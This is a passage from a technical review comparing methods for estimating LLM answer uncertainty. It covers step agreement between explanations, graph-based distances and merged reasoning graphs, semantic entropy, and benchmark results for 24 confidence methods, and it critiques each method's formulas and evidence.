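Tanneru, Agarwal and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Natural Language Explanations of Large Language Models*, compare explanations one step at a time. Their score is the COTA measure that Wang and Zhang later included in their review. For each step in one explanation, an entailment classifier looks for a step in the other explanation such that the two entail each other. It then does the same in the opposite direction. Chain agreement is the share of all steps that find a partner:

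$$\text{CoTA}(a,b) = \frac{1}{N_a+N_b}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{N_a}\max_{j} E(a_i,b_j) + \sum_{j=1}^{N_b}\max_{i} E(a_i,b_j)\Big)$$

Here $N_a$ and $N_b$ are the numbers of steps in explanations $a$ and $b$, and $E$ is 1 if two steps entail each other and 0 if they don't.

One of the paper's example questions says that Jake has 17 peaches, 11 fewer than Steven, and asks how many Steven has. Suppose a model explains its answer in these two ways:

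| Step | First explanation | Second explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Jake has 11 fewer peaches than Steven. | Jake has 17 peaches. |
| 2 | Jake has 17 peaches. | Jake has 11 fewer peaches than Steven. |
| 3 | Steven has 17 + 11 = 28 peaches. | "Fewer" means that we subtract. |
| 4 | | Steven has 17 − 11 = 6 peaches. |

Two steps in each explanation match steps in the other, so chain agreement is (2 + 2)/7 = 0.57. But the first explanation is right and the second is wrong, and they agree only on facts copied from the question. The formula gives a copied fact the same weight as the step that decides the answer. It also does not depend on the order of the steps, and a step that contradicts the other explanation lowers the score no more than a step that the other explanation leaves out.

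To score a question, Tanneru and colleagues take one explanation as the original and average its agreement with $N$ others:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\text{CoTA}(e_i, e_{\text{original}})$$

The other explanations come from two methods. One is to ask the same question five times at temperature 1.0. The other is to have a model paraphrase the question ten times ("How many peaches does Steven possess?") and ask for an explanation for each version. Paraphrasing can reveal that the reasoning depends on the wording of the question, which repeating the same question can't.

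Checking for entailment deals with much of the paraphrase problem, since two wordings of the same step should entail each other. On three sets of mathematics problems, five classifiers gave nearly identical distributions of scores, so the result depended little on the choice of classifier. Step matching does not similarly resolve the objection that a question can have several valid explanations. Tanneru and colleagues assume that the true reasoning stays the same when the question is reworded, so a second valid explanation counts as disagreement.

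### What step matching predicts

Tanneru and colleagues compared step matching with asking the model how confident it was in its explanation, which takes less computation. They used OpenAI's InstructGPT, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 100 questions from each of five sets, three of mathematics problems and two of commonsense questions. They asked for a confidence level for each step and for the whole explanation. They also asked for confidence in a second kind of explanation, in which the model lists the most important words in the question. Stated confidence averaged 94.46% across both kinds and was almost always 100%, so it could hardly separate good explanations from bad ones.

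Agreement between explanations varied more, and the paper concludes that correct answers come with more consistent explanations. Its significance tests support this only modestly. None of the ten comparisons between correct and wrong answers for GPT-3.5 was significant at the usual 5% level, while four of the ten for InstructGPT were, all on mathematics. On StrategyQA, which tests multi-step commonsense reasoning, wrong answers had slightly higher agreement in all four comparisons. Agreement was still higher for correct answers in 14 of the 20 comparisons overall, and with only 100 questions per set, the tests could easily have missed a small effect. But an effect this small would be of little use for deciding whether to trust a particular answer.

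The paper also tests whether agreement predicts faithfulness, meaning how well an explanation reflects the reasoning that produced the answer. The usual test is early answering. An experimenter gives the model the first step of its explanation and asks for an answer, then gives it the first two steps, and so on. If the model reaches its final answer long before the end, the later steps probably weren't needed. For an explanation with $n$ steps, faithfulness is

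$$F = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[\text{the answer after } k \text{ steps is the final answer}\big]$$

If the model gives its final answer after the fourth and fifth of five steps but not after any of the first three, faithfulness is 1 − 2/5 = 0.6. For InstructGPT, step agreement rose with faithfulness on four of the five question sets.

Faithfulness is a poor substitute for correctness, because a wrong answer can follow faithfully from a false belief. An explanation also scores 0 if the question is so easy that the model gets it right after a single step. The highest possible score depends on the explanation's length. The complete explanation leads to the final answer by definition, so the score cannot exceed 1 − 1/n, which is 0.67 for three steps and 0.9 for ten. These weaknesses also affect the two methods based on distances between graphs, because they were tested mainly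 with early answering.

### Distances between reasoning graphs

In *Understanding the Uncertainty of LLM Explanations*, Da, Liu and colleagues (2025) represent each explanation as a graph, a set of points (nodes) connected by arrows (edges). Unlike a list of steps, a graph can show that two facts are separate premises for the same conclusion. They build the graph by prompting the model in three stages.

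1. The model lists the sub-questions it needs to settle before it can answer.
2. It answers each sub-question separately.
3. After seeing worked examples, it connects the answers into a graph that runs from the original question to the result. The nodes are answers, and the edges are the sub-questions that lead to them.

Their example asks what season it is in Canada when it is summer in Australia. One node says that Australia lies in the Southern Hemisphere and another that Canada lies in the Northern. Both lead to a third node, which says that the two countries are in opposite hemispheres, and that node leads to one about opposite seasons. (The worked example in the published prompt nonetheless concludes that it is summer in Canada.)

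A graph also shows which steps the answer doesn't need. Da and colleagues call a node redundant if it lies on no path from the question to the answer, and they report the share of redundant nodes. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, had a notably high share. However, a model builds its graph in response to separate prompts, so the graph may not match the reasoning the model would write when simply asked the question.

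To compare two graphs, the method computes an edit distance, the lowest cost of turning one graph into the other. It first converts the text of each node and edge into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. Replacing one node with another costs 1 minus the cosine similarity of their embeddings, which is close to 0 for two wordings of the same fact. An algorithm finds the cheapest way to pair up the nodes, and does the same for the edges. The method then has to delete anything without a partner, which costs

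$$c_{\text{del}}(v) = 1 - \text{average similarity of } v \text{ to the other nodes in its graph}$$

Deleting a step therefore adds less to the distance the more that step resembles the rest of its graph. Suppose three pairs of nodes add 0.1, 0.1 and 0.5, and one leftover node has an average similarity of 0.7 to the rest of its graph, so deleting it adds 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. The nodes then contribute 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.5 + 0.3 = 1.0 to the distance, and the edges add to it in the same way.

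Embeddings give a graded measure of how similar two paraphrases are, where an entailment judgment gives only a yes or no, but they can also score contradictory explanations as similar. For example, "Canada is in the Northern Hemisphere" and "Canada is in the Southern Hemisphere" may have close embeddings even though the one word that differs decides the answer.

### Why variance is the wrong summary

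The method then has to turn the distances into a single score. Da and colleagues use the variance of the pairwise distances and interpret a higher variance as greater uncertainty. But variance measures how much the distances differ, not how large they are. The table shows three sets of five explanations, in which the distance between two explanations is 0 if they are the same and 1 if they are unrelated.

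| Five explanations | Mean distance between pairs | Variance over pairs | Variance over the full matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the same | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Four the same, one different | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| All different | 1 | 0 | 0.16 |

The distances between five unrelated explanations have the same variance over the ten pairs as those between five identical ones, so the score indicates that the model is certain in both cases. The published formula uses the full matrix of distances, which includes the zero distance from each explanation to itself. These zeros raise the variance for the unrelated explanations to 0.16, which is still lower than the variance for four matching explanations and one outlier. The mean distance is lowest for the identical explanations, higher for the set with one outlier, and highest for the unrelated explanations.

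Real distances are never exactly equal, and larger distances may also vary more, so the variance can still increase with disagreement to some extent, but the formula doesn't guarantee this. Several valid explanations that are about equally far apart would get a low uncertainty score only because of this flaw, and five unrelated wrong explanations would get the same score.

Da and colleagues tested the score on five models and report results for two question sets, GSM8K (school mathematics) and BoolQ (yes-or-no questions). A good uncertainty score should fall as faithfulness rises, so they looked for negative correlations. Their graph score had the strongest negative correlation in six of the ten combinations of model and question set, although they describe its advantage as consistent. The correlations ranged from −0.43 to 0.12, with both extremes on GSM8K. Step matching did best in two combinations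 and a simpler entailment score in the other two. They attribute the weaker results to models that often fail to produce a valid graph, naming Phi-4 and Llama 3 8B, but the graph score beat every alternative on both question sets with Llama 3 8B.

These correlations compare random groups of 20 questions, not single answers. A correlation of −0.43 means the score accounts for about 18% of the variation in faithfulness between groups. This correlation doesn't show whether the score can pick out wrong answers.

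### Adjusting for length and conclusion

In *Can We Trust LLM's Logic?* (July 2026), Revalor, Rehman and Pal change several parts of this approach. They ask the model for 20 explanations at temperature 0.7, each with three to six steps. The model marks which earlier steps each step depends on, so the graph comes from the explanation itself. GPT-4o then splits the steps into single facts, which become the nodes.

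Longer explanations have more parts to pair up or delete, so their edit distances tend to be larger. Revalor and colleagues correct for this by dividing the edit cost $C$ by the average number of nodes in the two graphs:

$$\text{nGED} = \frac{C}{(|V_i|+|V_j|)/2}$$

They then combine structural similarity with the similarity of the two conclusions, $S_{\text{concl}}$:

$$S = 0.4\,S_{\text{concl}} + 0.6\,e^{-5\,\text{nGED}^2}, \qquad d = 1 - S$$

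Suppose two graphs have 10 and 14 nodes and an edit cost of 6. The normalised cost is 6/12 = 0.5, which gives a structural similarity of 0.29. The distance is then 1 − (0.4 + 0.17) = 0.43 if the conclusions match perfectly, and 0.75 if their similarity is only 0.2.

When the researchers asked for 10 to 20 steps instead, the raw edit distance grew by a factor of 1.7 to 3.4, while the final distance usually changed little. For Phi-4 on medical exam questions, the raw distance rose from 13.5 to 25.1 and the final distance stayed at 0.32. The correction isn't perfect, since the final distance on two sets fell from 0.34 to 0.23 for a version of DeepSeek R1, a model trained to reason at length.

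The overall score uses the mean distance, which avoids the problem with variance:

$$\text{GRCS} = \frac{1}{1 + \text{mean distance}}$$

The conclusion term partly addresses the objection that an answer can have several valid explanations. Explanations that share only their conclusion have a distance of about 0.6 instead of 1, so five of them would score 1/1.6 = 0.625. Five identical explanations would score 1, and five with nothing in common would score about 0.5. The method therefore scores different explanations higher when they reach the same conclusion, but still much closer to complete disagreement than to complete agreement. It also compares conclusions by their embeddings, so "Steven has 28 peaches" and "Steven has 6 peaches" may count as similar.

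One of the paper's experiments bears on the objection. For each question, Revalor and colleagues showed the model its most typical explanation and asked for a different one that reused none of that reasoning. On StrategyQA, most of the alternative explanations left accuracy unchanged. This suggests that a model can often reach the same answer through different reasoning, though it can also get a yes-or-no question right by luck. Faithfulness fell in 55% of cases for Phi-4, 43% for Llama 3.1 8B and 15% for the DeepSeek model. The researchers take this as a sign that the forbidden explanation had contributed to the model's answers.

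The main results are harder to interpret. Across three models and five question sets, GRCS correlated negatively with faithfulness in 14 of 15 combinations, and in eight of them it had the strongest negative correlation of any score. The paper counts this as success because an uncertainty score should fall as faithfulness rises. But the GRCS formula gives a higher score when explanations are more alike, so it measures agreement rather than uncertainty. Taken literally, the result means that explanations were less faithful when they agreed more, which is the opposite of what Tanneru and colleagues mostly found.

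The paper attributes the negative correlation to a model's tendency to repeat one flawed shortcut, which it claims GRCS can detect. But a repeated shortcut produces similar graphs and therefore a high GRCS, as does a sound explanation that the model gives every time. Easy questions could also produce a negative correlation. The model's explanations for them may be nearly identical, and it may give its answer after one step, which early answering counts as unfaithful. High agreement would then go with low faithfulness even though the answers were right.

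The score also depends on which model splits the explanations into facts. When the researchers replaced GPT-4o with three other models, the new scores for Llama 3.1 8B correlated with the original ones at between 0.57 and 0.94. In a check of 1,500 graphs, the four models preserved the dependencies between steps in only 69% to 77% of cases.

### Merging explanations into one graph

One can also put all the explanations into a single graph and merge steps that have the same meaning, rather than measure the distance between separate graphs. Each sample then becomes a path from the question to an answer. This better handles the objection that a question can have several valid explanations, because two proofs of the same answer support the same final node even if they share no steps.

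Three methods presented at EMNLP 2025, a conference on language processing, score each answer by its support in a merged graph. CenConf uses centrality, a measure of how well connected a node is. PathConv uses the number of paths that converge on an answer, and PathWeight gives the paths different weights.

An answer's support in a merged graph can differ from its share of the votes. Suppose two of five samples end in answer A and three in answer B. The two explanations for A begin differently, share a middle step and then separate again before reaching A. After merging, either beginning can continue along either ending, so four paths lead to A. If the three explanations for B have no steps in common, only three paths lead to B. A therefore has more paths than B, even though B has more votes.

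Whether merging helps depends on the shared step. If the step is a fact needed to answer the question, reaching it from two independent starting points is good evidence, but if it is a common mistake, merging gives the mistake extra weight. Errors in merging can also distort the count. When the software fails to recognise a paraphrase, paths that should join stay separate, and when it merges two steps that differ in a crucial detail, it creates paths that make no sense.

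Revalor and colleagues also use centrality to choose an answer, but without merging the graphs. Their method scores each explanation by its similarity to all the others, adds a bonus if its individual facts also appear in them, and returns the answer from the highest-scoring explanation. On Llama 3.1 8B, this was less accurate than choosing the most common answer, by 7.6 percentage points on GSM8K and 9.0 on medical exam questions. On the DeepSeek model, it was equal or slightly better, but the gains weren't statistically significant.

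The researchers defend the loss of accuracy on the smaller model by arguing that a vote rewards lucky guesses. They looked at questions where only one of the two methods was right and checked whether its reasoning was sound. On average, it was sound in 79.5% of the cases where the central explanation was right and 57.6% of those where the vote was right. However, the two methods faced different tests, because the central explanation only had to be sound itself, while a vote passed only if most of the explanations behind it were sound. Also, a faulty explanation doesn't make a correct answer wrong, which matters to someone who wants to know whether the answer is correct.

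### Measuring the complexity of the merged graph

In *GUT* (September 2026), Liang, Hu and colleagues use a merged graph to measure a model's uncertainty about a question as a whole. They reason that a model with many plausible continuations at each step produces a more complicated graph than a model with only a few.

GUT draws ten explanations at temperature 1.0, using ten calls to the language model, and merges two steps if an entailment classifier finds that each entails the other. The method of Da and colleagues needs $L(n+2)$ calls for $L$ graphs with $n$ sub-questions each, or 30 calls for five graphs with four sub-questions each. However, GUT requires token probabilities because it bases each node's uncertainty on the least certain stretches of text in that step.

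Liang and colleagues define three measures of complexity. Width adds up the uncertainties of the nodes at the level where the graph has the most alternative steps. Height adds them up along the longest path. The third measure, uncertainty propagation, treats the graph as a small neural network in which each node passes part of its uncertainty on to the nodes that follow:

$$h_v = \phi\Big(U(v) + 0.2\sum_{u \to v} h_u\Big)$$

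$U(v)$ is the node's own uncertainty, the sum runs over the nodes that lead directly to $v$, and $\phi$ is a fixed function. All the answers feed into one extra node with no uncertainty of its own, whose output is the score.

A small example shows how this treats different explanations for the same answer. Suppose three samples each have two steps and an answer. Every node has an uncertainty of 1, and $\phi$ leaves its input unchanged.

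- If all three samples are the same, they merge into one path. The values along it are 1, then 1.2, then 1.24, and the final score is 0.2 × 1.24 = 0.25.
- If the steps all differ but the answer is the same, the answer node has a value of 1 + 0.2 × 3.6 = 1.72, and the final score is 0.34.
- If the steps and the answers all differ, the final score is 0.2 × 3 × 1.24 = 0.74.

With propagation, uncertainty rises a little when explanations take different routes to the same answer and triples when they reach different answers. Propagation is therefore one of the graph methods less vulnerable to the objection that an answer can have several valid explanations. Width is more vulnerable, because it counts three different valid steps at one level as three alternatives even if they all lead to the same answer.

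Liang and colleagues test their measures directly against correctness, using four sizes of the Qwen3 model and five question sets. They report that propagation beats the best of 45 other scores by an average of 13.33% in AUROC. On the four-billion-parameter model, propagation had an AUROC of 0.87 on GSM8K, 0.80 on MATH-500 (harder mathematics problems) and 0.89 on a set of competition problems, compared with 0.65, 0.53 and 0.57 for the variance score of Da and colleagues. Merging equivalent steps contributed more to the result than the token probabilities did, so most of the information comes from how the explanations overlap.

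These are the developers' own figures. On GSM8K, 24 of the 45 rival scores had an AUROC below 0.5, so they ranked wrong answers above correct ones more often than not. One score based on contradictions between samples had an AUROC of only 0.25. Reversing it would give 0.75, which is higher than the best rival in the table, at 0.65. These results suggest that some of the rivals were applied backwards or work very badly on long explanations. With that score reversed, propagation would still be ahead at 0.87, but its lead on GSM8K would shrink from 0.21 to 0.12.

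### Complexity as a training reward

If a complicated graph is a sign of error, training a model to produce simpler graphs might make it more accurate. Liang and colleagues tried this with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples several responses to a question and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. Their reward was a proxy for graph complexity, computed from the token probabilities of each response, that favours responses in which the model concentrates its probability on a few tokens at each step. They used a proxy because, they argued, merging steps makes graph complexity itself impossible to differentiate, though reinforcement learning doesn't normally need a differentiable reward. The proxy correlated only weakly with graph complexity, at 0.14 to 0.36 on the mathematics sets.

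The table shows accuracy on MATH-500 before training, after training with the uncertainty reward, and, for comparison, after ordinary GRPO training.

| Qwen3 model | Before training | Uncertainty reward | Ordinary GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 18.0% | 21.4% | 23.4% |
| 1.7 billion | 42.2% | 43.0% | 46.4% |
| 4 billion | 53.8% | 57.0% | 61.0% |
| 8 billion | 64.2% | 64.8% | 66.6% |

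The uncertainty reward lowered all three complexity measures on every model. Across all models and question sets, the paper reports that uncertainty fell by an average of 13.95% and accuracy rose by an average of 1.93%. On MATH-500, the gains for the 1.7- and 8-billion-parameter models are smaller than the margin of error.

Ordinary GRPO improved accuracy more than training with the uncertainty reward did on all four models, and it hardly changed the complexity of their graphs. On the four-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose by 7.2 points while the propagation score stayed at 0.40. With the uncertainty reward, the propagation score fell by 20%, but accuracy rose by only 3.2 points. A model can therefore become much more accurate without its explanations becoming more alike. Training with the uncertainty reward risks the reverse, because it rewards concentrated probabilities whether or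 not the answer is correct, and so could make a model repeat its mistakes more consistently.

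## The case for counting answers and setting explanations aside

Ordinary training made Liang and colleagues' models more accurate, but the models' explanations stayed about as varied as before. Researchers who prefer to count answers would expect this, because they regard an explanation as a way to reach an answer, and a reliable model can reach the same answer in different ways. In their view, a confidence score should depend on the final answers in the samples, and differences in wording or reasoning are noise.

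### Counting already averages over explanations

Xuezhi Wang and colleagues proposed the basic method, self-consistency, in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. The model reasons step by step several times, and the method selects the most common final answer. The share of attempts that give this answer can serve as a confidence score.

The model still writes an explanation before every answer, but nobody compares or weights the explanations. This loses less information than it seems to, because the count already averages over every explanation the model might write. The share of samples that end in answer $a$ is an unbiased estimate of $p(a \mid q)$, the sum over explanations from which Becker and Soatto start. With $M$ samples and a true probability $p$, the standard error of the estimate is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/M}$. If the model has an 80% chance of choosing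 Jupiter, the standard error is 0.18 with five samples, 0.09 with 20 and 0.04 with 100. More samples give a better estimate of how often the model chooses Jupiter, which may differ from the probability that Jupiter is correct.

Entropy, a measure of how widely a distribution spreads over its possible values, shows what the count leaves out. The entropy of explanations and answers together splits into two parts:

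$$H(E, A) = H(A) + H(E \mid A)$$

$H(A)$ is the spread of the answers, and $H(E \mid A)$ is the spread of explanations among samples with the same answer. In the planet example, five samples give five different explanations, so the total is $\log 5 = 1.61$. Four of the answers are Jupiter and one is Mercury, which gives $H(A) = 0.50$. The other 1.11, more than two thirds of the total, comes from the different explanations for Jupiter.

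Much of the dispute is about whether variation among explanations helps to predict correctness. If explanations vary as much for right answers as for wrong ones, including that variation in a confidence score only adds noise to the ranking. The weak results of Tanneru and colleagues' step matching and of Althoubi's weighted votes favour counting answers alone.

### Counting meanings

Counting is easy when the answers are letters or numbers, but answers to an open question can have the same meaning in different words, such as "Jupiter" and "the largest planet in the Solar System". Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced semantic entropy in 2023 to handle such cases, and Farquhar and colleagues published a version in *Nature* in 2024.

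As Wang and Zhang describe the method, it uses an entailment classifier to group responses with the same meaning. If $|z_k|$ of the $M$ responses fall into group $k$, the uncertainty is

$$U_{\text{SE}} = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \log p_k, \qquad p_k = \frac{|z_k|}{M}$$

Suppose the five responses to the planet question are "Jupiter", "It is Jupiter", "The answer is Jupiter", "The largest planet in the Solar System" and "Mercury". Correct grouping puts the first four together, and the entropy is $-(0.8\log 0.8 + 0.2\log 0.2) = 0.50$. If the classifier does not match "The largest planet in the Solar System" with "Jupiter", the groups have three, one and one members, and the entropy rises to 0.95, which makes the model appear nearly twice as uncertain.

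Entropy also depends on how the minority answers are split. When three of five samples agree and the other two share a different answer, the entropy is 0.67. When the other two also differ from each other, it is 0.95, although answer agreement is 0.6 in both cases. With five samples, semantic entropy can take only seven values, so many questions tie.

Ou and colleagues describe a version of semantic entropy that calculates each group's probability from the model's likelihoods for the responses instead of counting them. They class semantic entropy as a white-box method because this version needs token probabilities. Wang and Zhang class it as black-box because they count responses.

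Semantic entropy gives one score for the whole question, which can mislead when the final answer comes from a separate low-temperature response. If four of five samples choose Jupiter and the fifth chooses Mercury, the entropy is 0.50 even when the final answer is Mercury. Answer agreement would give Mercury a score of 0.2.

SelfCheckGPT avoids this problem by comparing the samples with the answer the model actually gives. For each sentence $o_j$ of that answer, an entailment classifier estimates the probability that each sample $y_i$ contradicts it, and the method averages the results:

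$$U(o_j) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \hat p(\text{contradiction} \mid y_i, o_j)$$

Suppose the probability is 0.05 for a sample that agrees with the sentence and 0.9 for one that doesn't. The uncertainty is then 0.22 if the model answers Jupiter and 0.73 if it answers Mercury. Because SelfCheckGPT scores each sentence separately, it can also identify one false sentence in a long answer.

A method called Deg does without groups. It averages the entailment scores $s_{\text{ent}}(y_i,y_j)$ over all pairs of samples and subtracts the result from 1:

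$$U_{\text{Deg}} = 1 - \frac{1}{M^2}\sum_{i,j} s_{\text{ent}}(y_i,y_j)$$

If every entailment score were exactly 0 or 1, this measure would equal the chance that two randomly chosen samples differ in meaning, which is 0.32 in the planet example. A related method, EigV, computes a count of distinct meanings that need not be a whole number. Ou and colleagues tested 21 methods on five models, using trivia questions, school mathematics and programming tasks, and these two methods performed best overall.

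### A benchmark of 24 methods

Wang and Zhang's benchmark from June 2026 is the broadest direct comparison of answers with explanations discussed here. It covers 24 methods that need only a model's text. The models are two sizes of Qwen3 (4 and 30 billion parameters), DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model. The questions come from four sets:

- TriviaQA, which asks for facts
- HotpotQA, which requires combining several facts
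- CoQA, which asks questions in a conversation about a passage
- TruthfulQA, in its multiple-choice form

From each set, Wang and Zhang used 50 questions for tuning and 500 others for testing. Methods that rely on repeated sampling drew five responses at temperature 1.0. All methods, including those that compare only answers, used step-by-step reasoning by default. GPT-5.1 judged whether answers to the three open-ended sets were correct.

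The table gives averages over the three open-ended sets and four models. Methods based only on the model's stated confidence appear in a separate table below.

| Method | Basis of the score | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| SteerConf | Stated confidence under different prompts, plus answer agreement | 0.826 | 0.16 |
| DiNCo | Stated confidence compared with rival answers, plus answer agreement | 0.817 | 0.13 |
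| Collab | Confidence after several copies of the model deliberate | 0.787 | 0.16 |
| SelfCheckGPT | Contradictions between the answer and the samples | 0.783 | 0.15 |
| Deg | Average entailment between samples | 0.782 | 0.14 |
| KLE | Entropy computed from a matrix of entailment scores | 0.781 | 0.13 |
| SNNE | Entropy computed without strict groups | 0.781 | 0.16 |
| EigV | Softened count of distinct meanings | 0.776 | 0.18 |
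| BSDetector | Answer agreement plus the model's check of its answer | 0.776 | 0.17 |
| SPUQ | Similarity of answers to reworded questions | 0.776 | 0.14 |
| Ecc | Spread of samples on a map built from entailment scores | 0.772 | 0.16 |
| SINdex | Entropy of groups formed with embeddings | 0.771 | 0.20 |
| SEU | Average similarity of embeddings | 0.765 | 0.21 |
| Semantic entropy | Entropy of groups with the same meaning | 0.761 | 0.16 |
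| PathWeight | Weighted paths in a merged graph of explanations | 0.760 | 0.19 |
| InvE | How answers change when the question is reworded | 0.756 | 0.12 |
| ArgLLMs | Strength of arguments for and against the answer | 0.721 | 0.20 |
| COTA | Matching steps between explanations | 0.698 | 0.28 |

Step matching came last on both measures. Wang and Zhang suggest that it penalizes differences between sound explanations too heavily. The ECE results support this. GPT-5-mini got about 95% of the CoQA questions right, but step matching had an ECE of 0.54 there, so its confidence scores must have averaged about 0.5 or less.

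PathWeight, which merges explanations into a graph, did much better than step matching. It did about as well as semantic entropy, which groups the answers, but required much more processing. Averaged over the four models, AUROC was 0.779 for PathWeight and 0.768 for semantic entropy on TriviaQA, 0.784 and 0.782 on HotpotQA, and 0.717 and 0.733 on CoQA. SelfCheckGPT scored higher than both on HotpotQA, at 0.803.

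With 500 questions and about 30% of the answers wrong, the AUROC for one model on one set has a standard error of about 0.02. The averages in the table have smaller standard errors, but a difference of 0.005 between them could easily be due to chance. The gap between step matching and the answer-based methods is at least ten times as large.

ECE is a weaker basis than AUROC for comparing the sampling methods. Many of them return an uncertainty on their own scale, which Wang and Zhang had to convert to a number between 0 and 1. The resulting ECE partly reflects this conversion, so Wang and Zhang rely mainly on AUROC.

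Methods that compare answers by entailment generally ranked them better than methods that use embeddings. Wang and Zhang say this is because embeddings can miss a disagreement about a name, date or quantity. They also suspect that GPT-5-mini words the same answer in more ways than the other models, which would hurt methods that depend on similarity. On TriviaQA, the AUROC of semantic entropy was 0.824 for the larger Qwen3 model and 0.708 for GPT-5-mini.

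### The leading methods also ask for confidence

The results support setting aside comparisons between explanations, but they don't show that counting answers alone is best. SteerConf and DiNCo, which had the highest AUROC in the table, both combine answer agreement with verbalized confidence.

SteerConf asks the same question under prompts that push the model towards more or less confidence. It multiplies the average stated confidence by two factors, one for how steady that confidence is and one for how often the most common answer appears:

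$$C = \mu \cdot \frac{1}{1 + \sigma/\mu} \cdot \kappa_{\text{ans}}$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the stated confidences, and $\kappa_{\text{ans}}$ is answer agreement. Suppose five prompts produce confidences of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0, and four of the five answers agree. The score is 0.80 × 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.54. If all five answers agreed, the score would still be only 0.68, because the confidences vary. This penalty can make the score too low for an accurate model. On CoQA with GPT-5-mini, SteerConf's ECE was 0.44, which Wang and Zhang attribute to the model's strong reaction to the most cautious prompt.

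A high stated confidence means little if the model is also highly confident in competing answers, so DiNCo divides the confidence in the chosen answer by the total confidence in that answer and its rivals whenever the total exceeds 1. It uses an entailment classifier to give less weight to rivals that repeat one another or don't conflict with the chosen answer. It then averages the result with answer agreement.

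If a model's stated confidence is 0.9 for Jupiter, 0.6 for Saturn and 0.3 for Mercury, and each rival answer gets full weight, the total is 1.8 and Jupiter's share is 0.9/1.8 = 0.5. With an answer agreement of 0.8, the final score is 0.65. Wang and Zhang simplified the method by asking for five candidate answers in one prompt, so their results may not match the original method's.

Averaging stated confidence over several samples did about as well as these combinations. The next table shows results for four ways of stating confidence. In each cell, the left figure is for one response and the right figure is for five.

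| How the model states confidence | Open-ended AUROC | Open-ended ECE | Multiple-choice AUROC | Multiple-choice ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One probability, after reasoning (CoT) | 0.722 → 0.808 | 0.23 → 0.12 | 0.758 → 0.809 | 0.17 → 0.11 |
| A probability for each of two answers (TopK) | 0.746 → 0.820 | 0.21 → 0.12 | 0.800 → 0.848 | 0.16 → 0.11 |
| Probabilities for several answers that add up to 1 (VPD) | 0.771 → 0.825 | 0.14 → 0.09 | 0.795 → 0.844 | 0.09 → 0.06 |
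| Phrases such as "not very sure" (Ling) | 0.698 → 0.790 | 0.25 → 0.15 | 0.746 → 0.782 | 0.20 → 0.16 |

With five samples, Wang and Zhang group responses by meaning, average the stated confidence in each group and choose the group with the highest average. VPD had the lowest average ECE in both settings. With only one response, its AUROC on open-ended questions was 0.771, compared with 0.761 for semantic entropy with five samples. Asking a model to divide its confidence among candidate answers can therefore be about as informative as counting answers across a few samples.

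Wang and Zhang varied the number of samples on the smaller Qwen3 model. For methods that compare responses, AUROC generally rose with more samples, as one would expect if part of their error is sampling noise. For stated confidence, AUROC fluctuated and did not improve as steadily.

### Multiple-choice questions

On multiple-choice questions, semantic entropy measures how the samples divide among the options. It doesn't have to group differently worded answers, so these questions are a cleaner test of counting. The table lists Wang and Zhang's results on TruthfulQA for the remaining methods.

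| Method | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| T3 | 0.858 | 0.13 |
| UF Calibration | 0.856 | 0.12 |
| ArgLLMs | 0.772 | 0.14 |
| SteerConf | 0.765 | 0.10 |
| Collab | 0.734 | 0.10 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.692 | 0.17 |
| PathWeight | 0.629 | 0.22 |
| COTA (step matching) | 0.502 | 0.17 |

Step matching ranked answers no better than chance, and PathWeight was only somewhat better. But semantic entropy also did poorly. A single stated probability, with an AUROC of 0.758, ranked answers better than the entropy of five samples. A model that has learned one of the misconceptions in TruthfulQA may repeat it in every sample, in which case the entropy is low even though the answer is wrong.

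T3, short for "Think twice before trusting", had the highest AUROC, and it relies on explanations. It prompts the model to explain why each option might be correct, then shows it all the explanations and has it give answers with probabilities. T3 uses the explanations as arguments for each option and doesn't measure how similar they are. Becker and Soatto's method uses explanations in much the same way, taking the model's answer probabilities after each one.

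This result is hard to reconcile with the claim that explanations add only noise, but it fits the narrower claim that the similarity of explanations is a poor measure of confidence. T3 was also less accurate on DeepSeek-V3.2, where 66% of its answers were right, compared with 78% of the model's ordinary low-temperature answers. Wang and Zhang suspect that explanations for wrong options interfered with the choice. A method that makes more mistakes may also make some that are easier to detect, so AUROC isn't strictly comparable between methods that give different answers.

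UF Calibration came close to T3 by combining a count with a test of each option. It measures uncertainty about the question from the entropy of the samples. It then replaces an option with "all other options are wrong" and checks whether the model still chooses that option. The confidence is one minus the uncertainty, multiplied by a score for how firmly the model sticks to the option.

### What the benchmark leaves open

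People who favour explanations can reply that Wang and Zhang chose questions on which explanations add little. Most of the questions are short and factual, and a model may answer a trivia question by recalling a name and then write reasoning to fit it. HotpotQA requires combining facts, but its answers are still short, and none of the datasets requires a long derivation in which one faulty step can change the result.

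How the explanations were prepared may also have hurt the methods that compare them. Wang and Zhang considered the original reasoning too long to process easily, so they used an extractor to turn it into structured steps. The extractor could have dropped a crucial detail or split two similar arguments differently. COTA and PathWeight depended on its output, but the answer-based methods did not.

The benchmark also didn't include the stable explanations method or the newer graph methods of Liang and colleagues and Revalor and colleagues. Its results are therefore evidence against step matching and weaker evidence against one way of merging explanations. They don't settle whether weighting explanations by plausibility works better than counting answers.

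Counting answers may also measure the wrong thing. *ChainUQ* (2026) argues that confidence in a response should also reflect whether its steps have logical support and together justify the answer. Its method uses a single response and combines signals from inside the model with checks on the reasoning. The quality of the reasoning matters more to someone who will reuse it, such as a student or an engineer, than to someone who needs only the answer.

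A fairer test would use problems that need many steps and apply every method to the same samples and final answers. It would compare results from the original reasoning and from more than one extractor's steps, to show how much the extractor matters. The models would have to supply token probabilities, which the stable explanations method needs, and every method would get a similar amount of computation. The most informative result would be how much an explanation score improves a ranking that already uses answer agreement. Two scores with the same AUROC may detect the same errors or different ones, and testing each score separately can't show which.

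### Evidence from longer reasoning

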